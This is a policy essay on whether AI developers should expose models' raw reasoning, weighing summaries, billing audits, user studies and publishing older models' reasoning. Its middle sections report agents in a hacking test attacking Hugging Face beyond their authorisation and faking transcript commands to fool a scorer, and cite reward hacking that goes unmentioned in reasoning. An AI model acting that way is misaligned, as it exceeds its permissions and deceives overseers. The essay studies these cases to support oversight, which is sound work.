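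The reasoning would still have some value even then. A model's actions are often enough to show that it deleted a file it shouldn't have touched. They are a poor guide to whether it recognised a test or failed a task on purpose, which is what people most need to know before they believe its test results.

The decline also makes it more important for someone other than the developer to measure it. OpenAI bases its claim that Astra is well aligned partly on reading the model's reasoning. Finding nothing alarming there is good evidence if the model writes down most of what matters, but weaker evidence if it can do half an hour's mathematics without writing anything. The public can't tell how much weaker from the developer's assurance alone.

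Google has published an example of such a measurement, from a small training run in which it studied how training affects the reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from the safety report for Gemini 4 Argon. Over the run, signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while words about hacking in its reasoning fell by 61%. The share of hacks that the model committed without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who read only the reasoning, and not the solutions, would have thought the model was becoming more honest.

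Outsiders can rarely study a leading model's reasoning and answers together. They may also need to do so long after the model's release, because people keep inventing new tests. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control over its reasoning than any current model, and that nobody knew this when it came out because the benchmark for measuring it didn't exist yet. OpenAI does not give the public the setting that turns Astra's reasoning off altogether, so independent researchers can't check the 30-minute figure or find out how much of it is due to contamination.

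## What do outsiders lose when they see only a summary?

A reasoning summary is hard to check because usually only the developer can compare it with the raw text. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* points out that outsiders have few tools for judging how faithful a summary is.

Any summary leaves things out, which is a problem only when a particular reader needs the missing part. In the late-parcel example, the summary was correct that the model was counting working days. That was enough for the buyer, who got the refund, but the shop needed the omitted line about the delivery type.

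### Customers looking for a fault

Suppose the shop discovers that it has been refunding delivery charges on express orders, which its rule doesn't cover. The summaries would show the model checking the policy and counting days, so the shop might reword the policy. But the raw reasoning contains the sentence "Record doesn't give the delivery type", which points to a missing field in the order record. Without seeing that sentence, the shop could spend days finding a problem that might take minutes to fix.

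In 2025, Google replaced Gemini's raw reasoning with summaries in AI Studio, its website for trying out models. It had already removed the raw reasoning from its API. Customers protested in *Massive Regression*, a thread on Google's developer forum. One had relied on the raw text to find flawed assumptions and improve prompts. Another had used it to check that the model was following custom instructions, and a third said it had helped enormously in tuning agents.

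The most specific complaint came from a customer who said the raw reasoning included objections to flaws in their work that the final answer left out, and that the summaries filtered out those objections too. "I do not want to guess if they understood what I said," the customer wrote. VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind* noted that readable reasoning had been one of Gemini 2.5 Pro's main advantages over OpenAI's o1 and o3, so Google gave up a selling point when it hid the text.

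A thread like this attracts people who are already annoyed, and some of them were also unhappy with the new model. Nobody measured how much longer it took to find faults. But Google's staff, who had every reason to play the problem down, largely agreed with the complaints. They conceded in *Massive Regression* that the summaries lacked the depth customers needed to debug prompts and check Gemini's assumptions. They promised better summaries and earlier notice of such changes, and one wrote that raw thoughts could well become "a critical requirement of all AI systems" as models did more of their work while reasoning. Gemini models have since come to do much more of their work that way, and Google's API still returns only summaries.

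### Stored data and unseen tokens

Customers also store text they can't read. If the shop keeps the encrypted blocks itself, its database may hold reasoning that includes a buyer's address, or something the model inferred about the buyer, such as that the buyer was probably lying about the parcel. The shop already has whatever the buyer typed, so it mainly lacks the model's inferences. If the buyer asked what information the shop held, the shop could hand over the messages and the order record but couldn't say what was in the block. It could delete the block if the buyer wanted the data gone. The encryption does protect buyers if somebody steals the database.

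Customers who see only a summary also pay for all the hidden reasoning tokens and have to trust the developer's count. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) gives an example in which a single request used 2,624 reasoning tokens, several times the length of the answer. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) uses the term "token inflation" for cases where a company increases the number of hidden tokens to raise the bill without necessarily improving the answer.

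Researchers have designed audits that leave the reasoning hidden. In *CoIn* (2025), the developer divides the reasoning into blocks and commits to a digital fingerprint of each one. An outside auditor uses the fingerprints to check how much reasoning there was, and tests whether a sample of blocks is related in meaning to the answer. PALACE predicts from the question and answer how long the reasoning should have been, and flags bills that are far from the prediction. A different audit, for cases where customers can read the reasoning, looks for suspicious patterns in the token counts.

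Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Token Inflation*, played the part of a dishonest developer and beat all three.

| Audit | Can the customer read the reasoning? | How the researchers fooled it | Extra tokens without detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoIn | No | Submitted the same reasoning several times over | 1,469% on average |
| PALACE | No | Manipulated the data that the developer supplies to train the auditor | 247% |
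| Statistical audit | Yes | Over-reported some counts and under-reported others | 50.85% |

At the CoIn figure, an honest bill of $100 for reasoning would become about $1,569. When the auditor rejected exact duplicates, the researchers added a few tokens to each copy and still achieved 687% inflation. The audit is weak because a block can be relevant to the answer even if the model didn't write it while answering.

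The largest percentage probably overstates the danger for long tasks. Nearly all the reasoning in the CoIn test was between about 500 and 1,800 tokens long, and Hoque and colleagues found that shorter reasoning generally left more room for inflation. The experiments also show only how much inflation a dishonest developer could hide, and they are not evidence that any developer does this.

Publishing the reasoning would help customers check their bills, but only partly. The same text can split into tokens in more than one way, so a customer who reads every word still can't be certain of the count. A developer could also pad the reasoning it shows, though readers might notice. Hoque and colleagues recommend evidence that the developer doesn't control, such as a certificate from secure hardware, a cryptographic proof of the computation, or a third party that runs the request again. Any of these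 could work with the text hidden, so billing is a fairly weak argument for showing customers the reasoning, though it is a good one for independent audits.

### Do users make better judgements when they see the reasoning?

An ordinary user might want to see the reasoning to decide whether to believe an answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested how well that works in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They showed high-school graduates eight hard problems each in mathematics, physics or chemistry, with answers from DeepSeek's R1. Half the answers were wrong. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but mostly not enough to solve the problems, and they earned a bonus for each answer they correctly judged right or wrong. The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five conditions.

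| What people saw besides the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judged correctly overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| The raw reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| An argument that the answer was right | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

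In the paper, people who saw the raw reasoning accepted many more right answers than people who saw only the answer, and almost exactly the same share of wrong ones. These figures don't support the abstract's claim that raw reasoning made people accept answers regardless of whether they were correct. But seeing the reasoning didn't make people better at catching errors, which is why most people ask for it.

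The 4.2-point advantage of raw reasoning over a summary comes to about eight judgements out of roughly 200, which could easily be chance. Participants also seem to have relied on whether the text impressed them. When they found the raw reasoning helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers, and 55.8% of their judgements were correct. When they didn't, they accepted only 35.6%, and 66.7% of their judgements were correct.

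In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) tested six formats for presenting reasoning on 50 participants, with a single error planted in some of the explanations. Participants preferred formats that set out a plan or split the problem into parts, but they were better at finding the errors in plain step-by-step text. The formats they preferred also led to more false alarms on correct reasoning, and to high trust with little willingness to check. A developer that edits summaries to please readers may therefore make errors harder to find. The explanations in the study averaged about four steps, though, and people may do worse with raw reasoning that runs to tens of thousands of tokens.

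*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that readers' trust depended mostly on whether they agreed with the model's answer, and that missing steps were the hardest flaw to spot. The second finding is a problem for anyone relying on a summary, because summaries leave things out.

*Watching AI Think* (2026) studied people discussing personal problems with a chatbot. Some saw no thinking, and others saw thinking that the researchers had written to sound either emotionally supportive or expert. The display changed how empathetic and trustworthy people found the chatbot. Displayed thinking can therefore work as self-presentation, whether or not it shows the user how the model reached its answer.

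A user who wants help with one answer probably loses little by seeing only a summary of the reasoning, and might gain more from a short case for and against the answer. Users as a group may still benefit when someone else reads the raw text carefully, using software to search it and comparing many conversations.

### Researchers working on substitutes

Independent researchers are best placed to do that reading, and the user experiments show their difficulty. Palod and colleagues studied how people respond to the summaries that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic display. They couldn't compare those summaries with the reasoning behind them, so they took raw reasoning from DeepSeek's R1 and had GPT-4o-mini summarize it. Lim and colleagues used GPT-5 but prompted it to explain itself in its answers, which is different from its private reasoning. Both studies used sensible substitutes, but neither can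 show whether a real commercial summary leaves out an error the user needed to see.

Researchers can use open-weight models to develop monitoring methods, repeat each other's experiments, and even change how a model reasons, but work on these models can't settle questions about a particular hidden model. If GPT-6.2 Astra began to omit uncertainty from its reasoning, studying R1 would not reveal the change. To detect it, outsiders depend on reports in which OpenAI chooses the tests and withholds some of the figures.

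*Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of methods for governing AI systems in use, classes monitoring by OpenAI's customers as structurally limited because they receive only summaries. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* adds that outsiders can't use interpretability tools on closed models either, since those tools analyse a model's internal activity and need its parameters. Raw reasoning is thus the only detailed record of a closed model's working that a developer could share without handing over the model. Without it, researchers have only the model's answers, its actions and whatever the developer chooses to summarise.

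### Investigating the Hugging Face attack

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the clearest example of what raw reasoning adds. OpenAI was running a hacking test called ExploitGym, in which an agent must break into a program through a specified weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag". Some tasks were impossible. Agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to leave messages in a shared software store. About 1,200 agents joined in, and around 700 went on to attack Hugging Face.

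OpenAI let three outsiders investigate, two from METR and one from Redwood Research. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they spent six days at OpenAI's offices and eventually received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' runs, all with raw reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. OpenAI said the transcripts were unredacted. METR took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

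These records changed the explanation of the attack. The agents had already worked out how to generate the correct flags, so they were not trying to steal the answers to a test, as some accounts say. They kept going because they expected a scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify a flag obtained in the wrong way, and they were looking for a way to fool it on Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI was running no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had.

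METR had an AI classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' transcripts. It rated the scorer as the main motive for about 60% and solutions or transcripts for about 30%. METR did not check these classifications in detail. An investigator with only the messages could also have learned some of this, because the agents discussed the scorer with one another.

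The messages would have been much less useful than the reasoning for finding out whether the agents knew they were doing wrong. One agent wrote in its reasoning, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope and continued, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, but none that did so. Someone who saw only the agents' actions could not tell these agents from the ones that never considered it.

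The reasoning also helped investigators when the record of actions was false. Agents learned to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another, and METR found this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. In one, an agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the transcript showed "SPOOFTEST". The agent's later reasoning showed that it had been testing the trick and that the test had worked. METR saw only small, obvious tests of this kind, though it could have missed subtler ones. The agents showed no interest in falsifying their reasoning, apparently because they thought the scorer wouldn't read it, and investigators can't count on that happening again.

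### The limits on that investigation

OpenAI set the dates that METR's investigators could examine and could remove any non-public information from their report. It also limited the public report to thirty verbatim extracts of reasoning, for intellectual property reasons, although the private version contained more than a hundred. METR had to paraphrase the rest, so the public mostly gets a summary here too, but one written by people independent of the developer. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions except where noted.

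The agreed questions didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. The investigators couldn't question the internal research model responsible for about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had shut it down. METR acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. A LessWrong commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and wanted a neutral body with the access and editorial independence of the NTSB, which investigates plane crashes in the United States.

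The investigation was originally scheduled to last two days, and the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts chosen by OpenAI staff. OpenAI later found that this set covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. It generously invited the investigators back twice and gave them a far more complete set, and they discovered only then that agents had falsified commands. Although they had been reading raw reasoning from the start, they would have missed this if they had stopped on schedule.

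They also had far more text than three people could read, since a single transcript could run to many millions of tokens. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5% or so of the agents, to read most of it. METR found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and could not rule out that Sol had been deceptive. Even OpenAI, which had access to everything, seems to have read too little at the time. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the company says it has since begun to examine its agents' reasoning much more closely.

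### What outside testing can replace

Outsiders can still learn a lot from a model's behaviour. According to *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026), independent researchers discovered that OpenAI's agents had attacked the software service RubyGems in May. The shop could also find its fault by running a hundred test orders with the delivery type missing and counting the refunds. When a fault is frequent and the customer already suspects it, a test like this is better evidence than the reasoning, because it measures what the model does.

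Testing is much less useful for rare faults. If a mistake happens once in 10,000 conversations, the shop would need about 30,000 tests for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once (1 − 0.9999^30,000 ≈ 0.95), and the tests would have to include the circumstances that cause the mistake without the shop knowing what they were. If it had the raw reasoning from the conversation that went wrong, it might need to read only that. It is also hard to infer intent from behaviour. O'Keefe and Winter also mention Anthropic agents that sent a false tip to a real police department. The police can't tell from the tip alone whether the agents were confused, thought they were in a test or meant to mislead.

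Developers can also point out that they sometimes show raw reasoning to evaluators under contract. METR's investigation is good evidence that this can work, and when a developer agrees to it, incident investigators regain much of what they lose with a summary. Such access helps researchers only if the developer picks them or the evaluators publish enough detail for others to check. It does almost nothing for customers. For example, an evaluator at OpenAI's offices in August could not have told the shop why its assistant refunded an express order in October.

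## Should companies publish the reasoning of models behind the frontier?

Developers could return the reasoning of older or smaller models as plain text and keep encrypting that of their newest models. This would let customers and independent researchers read more reasoning without showing rivals how the newest models reason.

After recovering hidden reasoning from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models, Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* that eventually disabling encryption for older generations "may be worth considering". They argued that, commercial concerns aside, a company could then draw on its many users to oversee its models instead of relying on a small set of safety researchers. They did not say how old a model should be or how the change would work.

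In the simplest version, a customer using an older model would receive readable reasoning instead of an encrypted block. The change should apply only to new requests, because if a developer published its old keys, anyone could read the reasoning stored in customers' databases and leaked logs, including whatever the model had inferred about people like the buyer of the late parcel.

The case for publishing is that a developer loses little by showing a model's reasoning once an equally able open-weight model shows its own. Publication would let many independent readers look for problems that a few chosen reviewers would miss. Those readers could also work out how to read and report on reasoning before they need to do it for a model that could cause serious harm.

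### A release date for GPT-5

The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The scale is arbitrary, with GPT-5 fixed at 150 and the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130. According to Epoch AI, when the index launched, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling in the length of tasks a model could complete.

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. In Epoch's summer 2026 figures, the first model with confirmed open weights to reach 150 is Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.41 and came out on 20 April 2026, 256 days after GPT-5. By then GPT-5 was clearly behind the best commercial models, since OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro scored 157.91. If OpenAI had taken three months from then for checks before switching off the encryption, customers could have read GPT-5's reasoning from 20 July 2026.

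The same method gives very different waits for other models.

| Commercial model | Released | Score | First open-weight match | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 17 March 2026 | 146.54 | DeepSeek V3.2 (146.64), 1 December 2025 | None |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 149.62 | Kimi K2.6 (151.41), 20 April 2026 | 5 months |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.00 | Kimi K2.6 (151.41), 20 April 2026 | 8½ months |
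| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 153.75 | None by 16 June 2026, when GLM-5.2 scored 152.72 | Over 6 months |

GPT-5's wait is long partly because commercial models hardly improved on it for three months. GPT-5.1, released that November, scored slightly lower. An open-weight model had already matched GPT-5.4 nano, a small, cheap model, so by this test OpenAI could have shown nano's reasoning from the first day. GPT-5.2's wait probably ended in July with Kimi K3. The model-testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) rated K3 as comparable to GPT-5.5, which is stronger than GPT-5.2.

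These dates are only approximate. Epoch's uncertainty range is 147.33 to 156.34 for GPT-5 and 148.62 to 158.04 for Kimi K2.6, so K2.6 may not have caught up. A cautious developer could wait until the bottom of an open-weight model's range passed 150. By mid-June 2026, more than ten months after GPT-5's release, no open-weight model listed in the summer figures had met that standard.

Scores also change when Epoch AI adds data. GLM-5.1, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, came out 13 days before Kimi K2.6. It scored 149.94 in the figures Epoch published in May, just below GPT-5, and 150.67 in the summer figures, just above GPT-5. Epoch's tables do not show whether GLM-5.1's weights were public. If they were, the summer figures would make GPT-5's date 13 days earlier.

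The example also assumes that two models with the same score are equally useful to a copier. Zhang and colleagues' results with R1 and GPT-5.4 mini roughly support this, but they cover only small student models, tested mostly on mathematics. Epoch warns that developers of open-weight models may tune them more aggressively for benchmarks. If so, Kimi K2.6 could match GPT-5 on the index and still be worse at ordinary work, and the calculated date would be too early.

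The gap between open-weight and commercial models can also be wider in some skills than it is overall. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, open-weight models trailed commercial ones by about four months overall in the first part of 2026, but by six to seven months in cybersecurity and about seven in a test of visual reasoning. A developer with a lead in hacking skills or vision would lose more from publishing its models' reasoning than the overall gap suggests.

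A considerable advantage of tying the date to an open-weight match is that the length of the secrecy adjusts to how well it works. The more hiding the reasoning slows copiers down, the longer open-weight models will take to catch up, and the longer the reasoning will stay hidden.

But the date also depends on other companies continuing to release strong models openly, and they may stop. Alibaba, which released the weights of earlier Qwen models, offered Qwen3.7-Max only through an API in May 2026. It scored 153.19, above every open-weight model then in Epoch's table. If others did the same, the match might never happen, so a workable rule would also need a deadline that applied even without one.

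### Where the frontier ends

A company that disliked the rule could technically comply by choosing a convenient measure. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated from Artificial Analysis's index that GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4 after only 3.4 months. But on Epoch AI's index, GLM-5.2 was 3.5 points short of GPT-5.4. That is about three months of progress at the rate Epoch AI reports for the commercial frontier since September 2024, about 14 points a year. OpenAI could therefore have published GPT-5.4's reasoning in June or kept it hidden, depending on which index it used.

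The choice could also work against developers. Claude Opus 4.8 came out on 28 May 2026, and Artificial Analysis rated Kimi K3 as comparable to it too. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that Moonshot opened K3 to customers on 16 July, and SemiAnalysis dates the release of its weights to 27 July. A rule that required only a match on this index would have made Opus 4.8's reasoning public within two months, when it was still close to the best model Anthropic sold. No developer is likely to accept that. A more reasonable rule would require an open-weight match and also that the model be clearly behind the best available one, as GPT-5 was by April.

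The day K3's API opened is the relevant date for judging when secrecy loses its commercial value, because Moonshot returns the model's reasoning to customers as plain text and a copier could start collecting it then. An independent researcher who wanted to run K3 without Moonshot's involvement had to wait another 11 days.

Redwood Research uses a simpler threshold in its proposal for reviewing how new model designs affect monitorability. The proposal would cover models at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier. Models below that threshold could count as behind the frontier. In mid-June 2026, the threshold would have been 154.72 on Epoch's index, the score of GPT-5.2 Pro. GPT-5.2 would have fallen below it, but so would Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was four months old and which no open-weight model in Epoch's table had matched. Using this threshold to decide which models'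 reasoning to publish would sometimes help copiers too much.

A threshold set in points can also give a different date from one set in months. Epoch puts the average open-weight lag since January 2026 at four months or eight points, but at the frontier's long-run pace, eight points would take nearly seven months. A developer could pick whichever measure gave the later date. It could also withdraw a model shortly before that date, since plain-text reasoning is useless if nobody can call the model. The rule would have to require the developer either to keep a published model available for some time, which costs money, or to publish a large sample of its reasoning on fixed tasks before retiring it.

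### What many readers would notice

Outsiders can find cases where a summary misrepresents a model's reasoning. Panfilov and colleagues noticed a considerable number of them while reading reasoning they had recovered for a study of a security problem. In one case, the summary of Claude Opus 4.8's reasoning on a 2025 AIME problem described a methodical start using the law of cosines. The recovered reasoning began by identifying the problem as a known one and giving the correct answer, 60, before any working.

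Anyone using AIME scores to judge how well Opus 4.8 reasons would want to know that. The researchers called the discovery incidental and didn't report how often it happened, so it justifies investigation but doesn't establish a rate. Anthropic's staff may already have known, but the public did not, and customers who saw only the summary had no reason to suspect anything.

Someone is more likely to notice a subtle habit in a model's reasoning when more people read that reasoning. If each reader independently has a 2% chance of noticing it, the chance that at least one does is 18% with ten readers (1 − 0.98^10 ≈ 0.18) and 98% with 200 (1 − 0.98^200 ≈ 0.98).

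This assumes that the readers miss things independently. Ten evaluators picked by the developer, working from the same files on the same questions, will probably miss many of the same things, so their real chance is likely to be below 18%. The variety of readers therefore matters as well as their number. The online shop knows that its order record has no field for the delivery type, but a safety researcher would not know this. In an example from Chen and colleagues, readable reasoning could expose the biased criteria of a hiring tool that favours certain groups. A rejected applicant's lawyer has a much stronger motive to look for those criteria than the tool's maker does.

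Outsiders would lose some of this variety if they all used the same AI model to search the text, as METR's investigators had to do with GPT-5.6 Sol. They would also make mistakes. If each of the 200 readers had a 2% chance of misreading something harmless as sinister, they would raise about four false alarms, which somebody would have to check. Public access works badly if the developer ignores reports, or if only the passages that look worst in a screenshot get attention.

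Some evidence suggests that people would use the access. Researchers who study how reasoning influences users, how often models mention hints, and how well monitors work have repeatedly used R1 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet because they could read those models' reasoning. Ordinary users probably wouldn't read much of it, and the user experiments suggest they are poor at catching errors in reasoning, so most of the benefit would come from a minority with a particular reason to read it and the tools to do so.

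Older models are also useful for practising evaluation. OpenAI says that when it released its monitorability tests, it added results for GPT-5.4 Thinking, GPT-5.2 Thinking, GPT-5 Thinking and o3 to reports it had already published. It evidently thought that measuring old models with new tests was worthwhile. If outsiders could read those models' raw reasoning, they could repeat the measurements and might find errors in the method, as OpenAI did with its sandbagging test.

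People also need to agree on conventions, such as how much of a long transcript to publish alongside an alarming sentence, and how often a model must write something before it counts as a tendency. It would be better to argue about these over GPT-5, which many people have used for more than a year, than over a new model in the week after it carries out an attack.

### How far findings carry over

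The proposal is much less useful if an old model's reasoning is a poor guide to a new one's. The evidence is mixed, but there is a fairly consistent pattern in which habits can persist across model generations even though reassuring measurements from an old model may not hold for a new one.

Panfilov and colleagues recovered reasoning from GPT-5 that was partly illegible, with repeated words and missing grammar. They found similar text in GPT-5.6 Sol, which they tested nearly a year after GPT-5 came out. They thought it was more common in GPT models than in Claude or Gemini, though they didn't count cases. Still, someone who had studied GPT-5's reasoning would have known to look for this in its successors, which might not have occurred to someone who had studied only Claude's.

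Measured rates are less stable. GPT-5.5 Thinking had little control over its reasoning, but a researcher who assumed the same of GPT-6 Astra a few months later would have been badly wrong. Smaller models aren't a dependable guide either. OpenAI trained a family of models, varying the computing used for initial training a hundredfold, then gave each the same reinforcement-learning problems. The medium-sized model's monitorability was noticeably out of line with the others', perhaps by chance, since OpenAI had trained each model only once.

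The reasoning of older models is also likely to be easier to read than that of newer ones, given the decline in readability that Pachocki and colleagues expect. A monitor that works on GPT-5 could therefore fail on its successors, and people who practised only on GPT-5 might trust the monitor too much.

So finding a problem in an older model is more useful than finding none. If outsiders found that GPT-5 often guessed at missing information without saying so in its answers, they could ask OpenAI whether GPT-6.2 Astra does the same, and OpenAI could check. A question about a specific behavior is harder to dismiss than a general request for openness. If they found nothing wrong, they would learn something about GPT-5 but very little about Astra.

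Customers depend less than researchers do on findings from an older model transferring to a newer one. The shop could give the older model the conversation in which the assistant refunded an express order, then read the model's reasoning. The older model might not make the same mistake, but if it wrote that the record lacked a delivery type, the shop would have found the missing field, whichever model it normally used. For work this simple, the shop could also switch to the older model and always have readable reasoning.

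### Why not study open-weight models?

The commercial argument for publication creates a problem for the proposal, because by the time GPT-5's reasoning is safe to publish, outsiders can already read the reasoning of a model at least as capable. Kimi K3 is therefore a better choice than GPT-5 for anyone who wants to study the most capable model with readable reasoning.

Publishing GPT-5's reasoning would add information about a model related to the ones OpenAI sells now. Moonshot's training methods and data differ from OpenAI's, so a habit in K3's reasoning may never have existed in a GPT model. The illegible text shows that such differences between developers' models can be easy to see.

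Developers have also often deliberately shaped the reasoning of open-weight models. Before R1's main reinforcement learning, DeepSeek trained the model on examples it had filtered and tidied for readability, and it later discarded reasoning that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs. MiniMax trained M1's reasoning with a reward model that turned out to favour length, so the company had to keep correcting for that bias. When Alibaba prepared the first reasoning examples for Qwen3, it removed those that showed guesswork.

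Alibaba's filter matters for oversight because the line the shop most needed in the late-parcel example was a guess: "Most orders are standard. Go with standard." A model trained on examples without guesses may guess less, or it may only write down fewer of its guesses. A researcher who found few admitted guesses in Qwen3's reasoning couldn't tell which had happened, and would learn nothing about GPT-5 either way.

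Commercial developers may shape reasoning in similar ways, and they disclose less about it. Open-weight developers usually publish at least part of their training recipe, so readers can account for its effects. If OpenAI published GPT-5's reasoning without describing how it trained the model, readers would have new evidence, but it would be harder to interpret than R1's reasoning.

Publishing the reasoning of old commercial models would add little to general research on monitoring methods. Its value depends on how much people care about how a particular company's models tend to behave. Most AI users rely on a few companies' products, so they have reason to care a lot.

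### Two partial precedents

OpenAI has already published the reasoning of a new model that was behind its frontier. It released gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025, two days before GPT-5. The open model scores 140.55 on Epoch's index, about nine and a half points below GPT-5, which is roughly eight months of progress at the frontier's usual pace. OpenAI was apparently willing to let competitors read and train on reasoning at that distance. The worked example would open up GPT-5's reasoning at about the same distance from the frontier.

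But OpenAI built gpt-oss for public release, so it could decide in advance what the model would reveal. It also had no paying customers for gpt-oss who might switch to a readable version. The release did not show outsiders how o3 or GPT-5 reasoned. It is good evidence that a developer can show non-frontier reasoning without serious harm to itself, but a weaker precedent for showing the reasoning of a commercial product.

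Anthropic went further than the proposal with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a commercial product. It showed the model's reasoning from launch in February 2025, when the model scored within a point of OpenAI's o1, then the top reasoning model on Epoch's index. Anthropic switched to showing summaries with its next generation of models, so this case isn't evidence of what would have happened if the company had waited until each model was out of date before showing its reasoning.

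The research that followed shows how long such access stays useful. When OpenAI compared its models' monitorability with other companies' in December 2025, it still used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was ten months old. OpenAI had every incentive to compare itself with its rival's best model, and Claude Opus 4.5 had come out the month before and scored nearly eight points higher. Under the proposal, newer models from each developer would at least keep becoming readable.

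### What rivals and attackers could learn

If outsiders can learn about new models from old reasoning, so can rivals. Chen and colleagues warn that full disclosure could expose a company's training strategies and data as well as its model's abilities. A competitor reading thousands of pages of GPT-5's reasoning might work out how OpenAI teaches its models to check results or recover from mistakes, and OpenAI may still use those methods.

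This objection has some force, but rivals and overseers mostly want different things. A rival would train on GPT-5's reasoning to gain its ability, and can already get comparable ability from Kimi K2.6. An overseer wants to know what GPT-5 tends to hide and where it tends to guess or cut corners, which is of little use for building a competing product. Their interests overlap in whatever the text reveals about OpenAI's methods, and nobody has measured how much a skilled competitor could infer from it. Chen and colleagues also see a public benefit in letting others train on disclosed reasoning, because it could produce small models that run on people's own devices and make people less dependent on a few companies.

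The risk is greater for new small models than for old large ones. If a developer has distilled a small model from its latest large one, the small model's reasoning may resemble the large one's even when its score is far lower. GPT-5.4 nano passes the test because an open-weight model matched it from its first day. But if OpenAI trained nano on GPT-5.4's reasoning, a rival might learn something about GPT-5.4 from nano's reasoning that it could not learn from DeepSeek V3.2. A developer could reasonably withhold a small model's reasoning until the large model it was distilled from was also behind the frontier, which here would mean withholding nano's reasoning until GPT-5.4 was behind it.

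Reasoning may also contain dangerous knowledge that the answer leaves out. Panfilov and colleagues accept this as a point in favour of encryption, because a model can then consider harmful information without passing it on. In their example, Claude Opus 4.8 was asked for advice to car makers on preventing theft. Its answer was harmless, but its reasoning covered how thieves exploit the weaknesses of particular cars.

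A model behind the frontier is not necessarily safe in this respect. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the open-weight GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. But anyone can already download GLM-5.3 and read all its reasoning. NIST, the US standards agency, found that Kimi K3 scored 32% on the ExploitBench hacking test, between the final scores of OpenAI's two student models. The test conditions may differ, so the scores are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that models with considerable hacking ability are already available with their reasoning visible.

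How much an old commercial model would add to what open-weight models already offer depends on how long its developer waits before publishing its reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier in cyber capabilities, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). A developer that published as soon as an open-weight model matched its model's overall score could therefore be some months too early to account for hacking risks. It could also require a match on a cybersecurity index and keep running its usual checks on requests to the older model. For biology and chemistry, where a mistake could be worse and public comparisons are scarcer, it could withhold the sensitive passages, as Anthropic did with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

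### Would developers polish the reasoning?

A developer that knows its model's reasoning will become public in eight months has a reason to make it presentable during training, which could make it less candid. The delay probably weakens the temptation, because an ugly passage from a superseded model is less embarrassing than one from the current flagship. Some temptation would remain, since journalists would ask whether the new model thinks the same way. OpenAI says it aims to avoid strong direct pressure on its models' reasoning, but it made that commitment about reasoning that customers can't read.

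Most of this problem does not arise with models already on the market. OpenAI and Anthropic trained GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 when they had no apparent plan to show anyone the models' full reasoning, so neither company can have polished it in anticipation of such a rule. These models' reasoning would also give outsiders a baseline for judging whether the reasoning of models trained after the rule took effect was less candid.

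## Can outsiders inspect reasoning without its being published?

A developer can show raw reasoning to some outsiders and withhold it from everyone else. Several developers already do this with a few evaluators, and researchers have proposed wider versions. For pluralistic oversight, it matters who picks the readers and what they are allowed to say afterwards.

### Different access for different users

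Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that companies had no common rule on showing reasoning, and proposed one. Universities and other non-commercial institutions would get the full raw reasoning, along with data such as the model's confidence scores. They would have to pass an ethics review for sensitive subjects, remove personal details and agree not to redistribute or commercialise the reasoning without permission. Businesses would buy licences for restricted access, with terms depending on the risk, the number of requests and the size of the company. Everyone else would get a concise step-by-step account with a prominent warning that it might be wrong.

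In the late-parcel example, a university researcher could see from the reasoning that the model had guessed the delivery type. The buyer probably couldn't, because the version for general users leaves out "speculative detours". The shop would need a licence, and Chen and colleagues don't specify how much of the reasoning a licence would cover.

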